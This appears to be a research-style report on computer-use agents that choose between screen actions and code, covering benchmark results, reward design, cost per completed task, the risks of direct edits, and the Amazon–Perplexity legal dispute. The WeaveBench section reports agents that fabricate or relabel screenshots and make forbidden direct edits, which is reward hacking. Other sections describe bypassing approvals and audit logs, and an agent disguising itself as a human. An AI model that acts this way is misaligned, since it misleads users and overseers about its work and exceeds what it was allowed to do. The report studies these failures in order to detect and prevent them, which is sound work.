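Claude used the screen for nearly all of these calls and still gained about as much as GPT-5.4. It often sent several actions at once, which partly offset the disadvantage of working through screenshots. Gemini gained most on tasks where CUA Driver had reached the 100-step limit. The share of calls made through one channel doesn't explain the differences in gains.

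The models also sometimes used one channel for looking and another for acting. In many tasks, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok each used the visual tool only to take screenshots and acted through accessibility data. This happened in about 30% of the tasks in which they used the visual tool. A rule that assigns each task to a single route would have prevented this combination.

A later version of Hybrid Computer Use gives some reason to doubt that more code is always better. Its instructions required the model to send all desktop input through the two desktop tools. GPT-5.4's shell commands fell from 15.1 to 8.5 per task, its calls to the desktop tools rose from 9.8 to 13.1, and its average score rose from 65.8% to 70.1%. Wang and colleagues also changed several other things, so the shift away from the shell may not have caused the improvement.

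Heavy use of the screen was also associated with high scores in *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba. Its benchmark gives an agent a running application, and the agent must write a new program that behaves the same way. For most of the 250 tasks, the agent can't see the original source code. It has to explore the application on the screen, write code, run its own version and compare the two. Hidden tests then operate the copy and check its data and appearance.

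GPT-6 Astra had the best average score, 58.1%, but passed every programmatic test in only 2.8% of the tasks. *RECREATIONWORLD* breaks down the calls of four models, and GPT-6 Astra used the GUI most among them. About 73% of its calls viewed or operated the interface.

This doesn't contradict StateAct's results. In these tasks, the application's on-screen behavior is the specification, so an agent that barely explores it won't know what to build. In many OSWorld 2.0 tasks, the facts are in documents and databases that code can read. The comparison covers only four models in different harnesses, and GPT-6 Astra may be the better model, so these results can't show that more screen use would improve another model's score.

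The same benchmark shows why an agent may need both routes to check its work. One copy of an Android battery app passed all of its visual tests but only 55.1% of its programmatic ones. The agent had not reopened the app after its final edits. For all four models, fewer than half of the runs ended with a restart and another look at the result after the last edit.

An agent that works through the screen can also write code. In a separate test on Windows applications, Claude Opus 4.8 either called each screen action separately or wrote scripts that combined several. Scores were similar, but with scripts the estimated cost per task fell from $90.50 to $41.58 and the time from 4.1 to 3.0 hours. Each task had only one run in each setting, so the exact saving is uncertain.

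### Training a model to choose

Adding a second route can make an agent worse. *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested five models on OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld with more than 150 extra tools. All five lost accuracy when they could use the tools as well as the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025) fell from 61.9% to 48.4%. Other tests on this benchmark had found small gains, so the loss isn't inevitable, but it is a good reason to test an agent with and without a new tool before relying on the tool.

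*Reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that receives the most reward, can improve these choices. UltraCUA used this method in 2025 to train a model to combine API calls with actions on the screen. However, a reward for finishing the task does little to teach the model which route to take, because completing it with 40 clicks receives the same reward as completing it with a single API call.

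Hu and colleagues therefore added two terms to the reward for their model, ToolCUA:

*R = R*(format) + *R*(accuracy) + 0.4 × *R*(tool) + 0.2 × *R*(length)

The first two terms reward valid output and a correct result. Each training task has a label for whether tools help. *R*(tool) is 1 if the run succeeds and the model uses at least one tool on a task where tools help, or none on a task where they don't. Otherwise, it is 0.

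*R*(length) compares the length of a successful run with that of other attempts at the same task. Suppose the average attempt takes 20 steps. A successful run of 15 steps is 25% shorter, so it gets 1.25, which adds 0.25 to the total reward after weighting. A successful run of 25 steps gets about 0.61, which adds 0.12. A failed run gets nothing from either term, so the model can't gain reward from them by stopping before the task is done.

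Examples of agents switching between tools and the screen are scarce. Hu and colleagues made their own from recordings of screen work by having a language model invent tools that could replace some of the recorded steps. The tools didn't have to run, because the recordings already showed the screen that should follow.

In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose between the screen and a shell. To label a task, they ran it 16 times with the screen only, 16 times with the shell only and 16 times with both, then compared success rates and, in close cases, the number of steps. A successful run earned extra reward if its use of the shell matched the label. The model lost reward for each shell command that failed.

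Both teams trained comparable models that could use only the screen, which makes it possible to separate the benefit of training from that of the second route:

| Model and benchmark | Untrained, screen only | Untrained, both routes | Trained, screen only | Trained, both routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolCUA, 8 billion parameters, OSWorld-MCP | 29.0% | 28.2% | 42.1% | 46.9% |
| HybridCUA, 9 billion parameters, OSWorld | 38.8% | 18.4% | 50.4% | 53.6% |

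Most of the improvement came from training of any kind, and the second route added another three to five points. HybridCUA also took fewer steps, averaging 14.0 per task compared with 22.1 for the version trained only on the screen. For comparison, Chen and colleagues list UltraCUA's 32-billion-parameter model at 43.7% on OSWorld.

The reward for choosing the shell mainly saved steps. Reinforcement learning shortened runs by 29% with the reward and 18% without it, while accuracy was only slightly lower without it. The trained model seems to have learned to divide work sensibly between the shell and the screen. It used the shell for 84% of its steps in operating-system tasks and the screen for 74% of its steps in Chrome. It also checked results almost entirely through the shell.

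*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger effort at Alibaba to train a model to operate phones, desktops and browsers. The model can click, run shell commands, call APIs, ask the user a question or send several actions together. Alibaba first trained it on recorded runs, using a vision model to pick out the steps that advanced the task or recovered from an error. It then used reinforcement learning, with programs that checked whether the final state was correct. On desktop tasks, clicks and shell commands became the two most common actions, and more than 40% of the model's outputs contained several actions. The model scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified. On OSWorld 2.0 it completed 13.9% of the tasks, with a partial score of 40.0%, well below GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with Hybrid Computer Use.

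Most people who give an agent access to software can't train a model, but they can use Chen and colleagues' labelling method. For a recurring job, they can run a sample several times through each route on copies of the data, then write the better route into a skill.

### What a completed task costs

A cheap attempt isn't a bargain if it usually fails. A simple way to compare agents is to divide the cost of an attempt by the share of tasks they complete. For Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, the screen-based harness cost $72 / 0.206, or about $350 per completed task. StateAct cost $7.80 / 0.269, or about $29. The same calculation for the other systems gives:

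| Harness and model | Cost per attempt | Tasks completed | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-based harness, Claude Opus 4.8 | $72 | 20.6% | $350 |
| StateAct, Claude Opus 4.8 | $7.80 | 26.9% | $29 |
| CUA Driver, GPT-6 Astra | $10.05 | 31.5% | $32 |
| Hybrid Computer Use, GPT-6 Astra | $10.03 | 32.4% | $31 |
| Official leaderboard entry, Claude Opus 5 | $28.43 | 31.4% | $90 |
| Hybrid Computer Use, Claude Opus 5 | $22.67 | 35.2% | $64 |

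Small differences in the table mean little, because the models differ and StateAct's result comes from an earlier release of the benchmark. The figures also leave out the work of checking which tasks the agent completed. Success rates are near 30% and a final check passes most faulty work, so a person has to look at every result.

When people have to check the work, a higher success rate can save more money than a cheaper attempt. If each review costs *c*, the cost per completed task is (cost per attempt + *c*) / success rate. With a hypothetical review cost of $20, StateAct costs about $103 per completed task and Hybrid Computer Use with GPT-6 Astra costs about $93. StateAct is cheaper only when a review costs less than about $3.

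### When building an interface pays off

If a program has no usable interface, the choice is between paying for screen work each time and paying once to build something better. The number of completed tasks needed to recover the cost is:

break-even number = build cost / saving per completed task

Bechard and colleagues measured running costs in tests with business software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the browser agent cost $3.29 per task and succeeded 72.2% of the time, which works out to $4.56 per completed task. The agent with one general API tool cost $0.15 per task and succeeded 73.5% of the time, or $0.20 per completed task. At a saving of about $4.35 per completed task, an API that cost a hypothetical $2,000 to build would pay for itself after about 460 completed tasks.

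The break-even point depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 cost only $0.59 per completed task in the browser and $0.26 with a terminal and the API. At that saving, it would take about 6,100 tasks to recover the same $2,000. As screen agents get cheaper, a new interface becomes harder to justify on cost alone.

Interfaces also need upkeep when the program changes. If upkeep costs a hypothetical $200 a month, the agent must complete about 46 tasks a month to cover it at Sonnet's prices, or about 610 at GPT-5.4's. If each of the 40 payment reminders counts as one task and the company sends them once a month, the interface would never pay for itself with either model.

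## How bypassing the GUI goes wrong, and when it is not allowed

An agent that bypasses the GUI can leave a program in a state the GUI would never have produced, or break a rule the GUI enforced. A check can usually find a faulty state, but a broken rule may leave no sign, because the agent can get the right result by a forbidden method.

### Stale copies

A program usually works on its own copy of an open file, so a change on disk may not appear in its window. Li and colleagues describe a WeaveBench run in which GPT-5.4 had to run a Word document through the converter pandoc and check the result in LibreOffice Writer. The agent edited the text inside the file directly, then opened the document in Writer, which showed the old text because LibreOffice had kept an earlier version. The agent concluded that its edit had failed and repeated the procedure, which overwrote the correct file with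 an out-of-date one. The run scored 0.21 out of 1.

If two views of the same data disagree, one is probably stale. The agent can't tell which from the disagreement alone, so it should reread the file and reload the window before it writes anything. In this run, rereading the file would have shown that the edit was already there.

Mix-ups of this kind accounted for 4.0% of 1,968 failed runs by 13 models. In some of those runs, the agent had no screen, so the share is probably higher among agents that can use both routes. An agent that makes this mistake can destroy work it had already finished.

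An agent can often avoid the problem by checking whether a document is open before editing the file. LibreOffice and Microsoft Office place a lock file next to a document while someone is using it. Web pages have no such marker. A browser tab opened before an API call may keep showing the old record, and some forms send back every field when the user presses Save. Someone who corrects a phone number in that tab could then undo the agent's change to the address.

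### What a direct edit can skip

When a person presses Save, the program may do more than store the new value. It may reject an impossible date, update other records, add an entry to the audit log and notify people. An agent that edits the underlying file or database directly can skip all of these steps.

SQLite, a small database that many desktop and phone programs use, normally doesn't check links between tables unless a program turns the check on each time it connects. A script that deletes a customer without turning the check on can leave behind invoices linked to a customer who is no longer in the database. According to Li and colleagues, tags in the note-taking program Joplin, like spreadsheet formulas, update when a change goes through the program but not when something writes directly to the file.

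Audit records can go missing even when the change stays inside the platform. In ServiceNow, a server script can switch off business rules for a change, and the platform then leaves that change out of its audit history. An administrator may do this to speed up a large import, but an agent that copies the technique from an old script may turn off the rules and the auditing by accident.

| What the edit may skip | Sign | Check |
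|---|---|---|
| Validation | A record refers to something that doesn't exist, or the program later reports an error | Run the program's integrity check, then open a changed record and save it |
| Linked updates | A total, tag list or search result still shows the old value | Recalculate or rebuild the index, then read the dependent value |
| Undo history | Undo is unavailable, or reverses an earlier change | Before editing, make a copy and confirm that it opens |
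| Audit record | The record's history has no entry for the change | Read the history, and tell whoever relies on it about the gap |
| Notifications | The event exists but nobody has heard about it | Look in the mail log or ask one recipient |

Li and colleagues note that graphical editors, too, sometimes break the format rules for PDFs, spreadsheets and SVG images without warning. It is therefore worth running a format checker on important files whether or not the agent bypassed the GUI.

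### Checking after a bypass

Suppose that an agent has to change the payment terms of 40 customers from 30 days to 14 in the invented accounting program, and that the only way to do this in bulk is to edit the database. Before it starts, it should have everyone save their work and close the program, then copy the database. Afterwards it can check the result in three steps:

1. **Reload.** Open the program again, so that it reads the new data instead of showing what it had in memory.
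2. **Read back the saved state.** Query the database afresh. The values still in the script's memory show only what the agent meant to write.
3. **Look at the rendered result.** Open a few of the customers in the program and preview an invoice, to confirm that the new terms and due date appear.

The second step should cover the records that the agent was supposed to leave alone. If `before` and `after` hold every customer record, listed by ID, and `intended` is the set of 40 IDs, two lines are enough:

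```python
changed = {k for k in before.keys() | after.keys() if before.get(k) != after.get(k)}
print(len(changed), changed == intended)
```

The result should be `40 True`. The agent must also confirm that each of the 40 records is now set to 14 days. If any check fails, it should find out why before it edits the database again, or it may repeat the mistake from the LibreOffice run.

The errors these steps catch justify the small effort they take. Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest decisive mistake in 122 genuine failures and found more problems with planning, or with checking and responding to feedback, than with carrying out actions on the screen. The routine won't catch a value that the agent misread in its sources, so every step will pass even if the agent has the wrong list of 40 customers. Misread values were also the main weakness of StateAct's final check.

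### Limits that somebody intended

Some of the GUI's limits are accidents of design, and others are there on purpose. A dialog box that asks "Delete 40 records?" gives the person a last chance to stop. A greyed-out Approve button may mean that a manager has to approve the payment. A mail program that sends at most 50 messages an hour may be keeping the company's address off spam lists, and a script that connects directly to the mail server removes that protection. Whether the agent may go around such a limit depends on who set it and what they have said:

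| Situation | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with the authority has allowed the bypass | The user asks for a script and supplies an API key for the job | Use the key, within the permissions it carries |
| Nobody has said | The user asks for 40 corrections and mentions no route | Use supported routes and the access it was given, and ask before going further |
| The user has forbidden it | The user says to make the change in a particular panel | Use the panel, or report that it can't |
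| The service's owner has forbidden it | The site's terms ban automated purchases | Stop and tell the user |

The user's permission covers only what the user controls. An employee can tell an agent to skip the confirmation when deleting the employee's own drafts, but can't authorize it to approve payments that need a manager's sign-off.

If no one has said whether an agent may bypass the GUI, it has to judge what access the user meant to give. The lack of a button for an action is weak evidence that the action is forbidden. An agent that was given a key to the user's calendar can reasonably call the calendar's API without asking. If it finds an administrator's password in a file on the same computer, it could technically use that too, but nobody gave it the password for this job, so it should ask before using it. It should also ask first if bypassing the GUI would skip a confirmation, an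 approval or a record of who did what.

A user who tells an agent to use a particular tool may have a good reason beyond preference, such as testing whether the panel works or recording a demonstration for new staff. If the agent edits the file instead, the document will look right, but the agent won't have tested the panel.

### When agents replaced the required work

Li and colleagues examined 2,209 WeaveBench runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, of which 1,735 failed. They attributed 35.2% of the failures (about 610 runs, or 28% of all runs) to *reward hacking*, in which an agent produces something that appears to meet the requirements without doing the required work. Half of these cases involved made-up images, such as a drawing of a program's window in place of a screenshot. The rest involved invented measurements, reused or relabelled screenshots, and direct edits where the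 task required the agent to work in the GUI.

In one run, GPT-5.5 was told to reorder five sections of a document using LibreOffice Writer's Navigator panel and to supply three screenshots of the panel in use. It edited the document's file instead and staged three dialog boxes to pass as the panel in the screenshots. Its reasoning shows that it had noticed it was restricted to the panel before it worked around the restriction. Li and colleagues distinguish this from runs in which an agent returns to the shell out of habit, although the user doesn't get what they asked for in either case.

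The agents had clear instructions. Every run began with a rule against fabricating screenshots, which also told the agent what to do if it couldn't capture one. It could leave a short note explaining why and lose only the credit for that image. Three runs show how differently agents responded to an obstacle:

- GPT-5.4 couldn't install the network tool Wireshark. It left notes explaining the missing screenshots and scored 0.67.
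- Opus 4.7 couldn't start DS9, a viewer for astronomical images. It plotted the data with other software, saved the plots under the names required for the DS9 screenshots, and scored zero.
- Opus 4.7 couldn't get a panel to open in CloudCompare, a program for 3D scans. It decided not to fake the screenshots, but then stopped without delivering anything or explaining why, and also scored zero.

The agent had first hit a real obstacle in the environment, such as a missing program, in only about 30% of the runs with reward hacking. Reward hacking made up 46% of GPT-5.5's failures and roughly 30% of Opus 4.7's. Across all 13 models, it made up a larger share of failures for models with higher pass rates, while weaker models more often stopped without producing much. Better models' failures may therefore be less frequent but harder to notice.

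These shares probably don't apply to ordinary office work. WeaveBench requires screenshots in nearly every task, which gives agents unusually many chances to fake them, and the 2,209 runs repeat the same 114 tasks. GPT-5.5, one of the three models, also judged the runs, including its own. It could label something a hack only if it was highly confident and could quote evidence from the record, and people reviewed its verdicts.

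Checking only the finished files would have missed much of this. A judge that saw only GPT-5.5's final output passed 61 of 114 tasks (53.5%). When the judge had access to the record of the agent's actions, it passed 38 (33.3%). Someone who needs proof that an agent used the GUI should therefore have the harness take the screenshots, and keep a log that the agent can't edit.

The log has to contain the commands themselves as well as the tool names. GPT-5.5 often moved the mouse or took screenshots by running shell commands. Only 33.9% of its calls were GUI work when classified by tool name, compared with 62.9% when classified by what they did. An auditor who looked only at tool names would have wrongly concluded that many of the calls that did GUI work had bypassed the GUI.

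*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports that Meta said in August its agents had acted in unexpected ways during cybersecurity testing. Such tests can show that agents sometimes go beyond what their developers intended, but they are poor evidence of how often an agent will do so in a payroll system.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

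The best-known dispute over a service owner's ban concerns an agent that doesn't bypass the GUI. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't allowed in the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

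Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of password-protected parts of Amazon while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that the judge found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". An appeals court suspended the order later that month.

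On August 4, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read this to mean a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes its conclusion that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's own browser contacted Amazon and, on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never did so directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using such a browser.

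The court kept the decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and it noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Such terms mattered in an earlier case, recounted by Ropes & Gray, in which the data company hiQ won an appeal when the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public LinkedIn pages was not unauthorized access. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

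Amazon asked the appeals court to step in again, and on September 10 the court refused, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The dispute then returned to the lower court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported on September 21 that Amazon had accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on what those servers do, so different facts about them could change the result.

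The ruling removes one legal risk for people who run agents, but only in one part of the United States and for one kind of agent design. The agent may still break the site's terms, which the user agreed to.

### Agents that hide what they are

A service can apply its rules for agents only if it can tell which visitors are agents. Arkose Labs' *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense* divides agents into three groups. Some identify themselves, for example by signing their requests cryptographically. Others are malicious. Agents in the middle group don't identify themselves but are very likely acting for a real customer, and Arkose Labs names Muse and Instinct as examples. The company sells protection against unwanted automated traffic, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this middle group.

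Meta announced Muse, a personal agent, on September 8, 2026. Loosemore, who runs the experimental bin-collection site, examined its behavior later that month and concluded that it "works pretty hard to pretend it's a human". Loosemore had earlier drafted a procedure for services to follow when an agent visits, but now considers it idealized because the service must first be able to detect the agent.

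Amazon has blocked Muse from its store. The August ruling might not protect Muse as it protected Comet, because of where the two agents run. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. If that machine contacts Amazon directly, Amazon could argue that Meta is the one accessing its computers. Ropes & Gray warn that courts may rule differently when an agent communicates with another company's servers without going through the user's device.

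Some site owners ban agents entirely. The technology blog Wandering Thoughts blocks them with a page titled *You appear to be an AI crawler or using an AI agent*, which says the ban applies whether or not a person is behind the agent. The author blames abuse by crawlers that collect text for language models. One of the blog's checks compares a visiting program's stated name with a public list of AI crawlers and agents. This kind of check mostly catches agents that identify themselves honestly, which gives the others a reason to stay disguised. Loosemore's API-only functions are meant to reverse that incentive.

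Disguising an agent as a person also makes its mistakes harder to correct. A shop that knows an agent placed an order can ask the customer to confirm an unusual quantity, but the shop has less reason to ask if the order looks like the customer's own choice.

### Whether an agent should have the same access as its user

The simplest argument for equal access is that the user already has permission and has merely chosen a different tool. *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* (Knight First Amendment Institute) describes the decision in these terms. The institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law. Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Mozilla, the digital rights group EFF and others also supported Perplexity. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's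 AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes their point that the assistant works on a page that the user's browser has already received and displayed.

Competition is another argument against letting shops use hacking law to keep out every agent they dislike. They could favor their own assistants or decide which ones their customers may use. The appeals court wrote that the order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

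The opposing argument starts from the service's ownership of its computers. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), written before the August ruling, relies on a 2016 decision about Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Facebook users had willingly shared their passwords with the company, but the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could still block it. At the June hearing in Amazon's case, one of the judges suggested a similar comparison, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. The judge said that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia.

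An agent may also use the same access differently than a person would. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amazon complained that purchases by bots "degraded" the shopping and customer service experience. Amazon has a commercial interest in people looking at its pages, but some services do rely on people being slow, and an agent removes that limit even if it clicks the same buttons. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, recalls a 2007 case about software that helped brokers quickly buy scarce concert tickets. Ticketmaster won against the software's maker on several legal grounds, although the brokers arguably operated the software.

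Goldman doesn't think there is an easy answer. Owners need to be able to keep out hostile traffic, but they will also claim more control than they need. If every site can set its own binding rules about software, people may unknowingly break some of them just by going about their day.

Equal access seems most reasonable when the agent does what its user could have done by hand, at a similar pace and through the user's own account. The argument is weaker for an agent that sends thousands of requests, because the user never had that access in practice. Neither side gives a good reason for an agent to pretend to be a person, since a user can want the agent treated as a tool and still tell the shop about it.

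Until the law is clearer, someone who sends an agent to another company's service should read the terms first and use the official API if there is one. If the service blocks the agent, the agent should report this and let the user decide what to do next, because the user could lose the account if the agent disguises itself and tries again.
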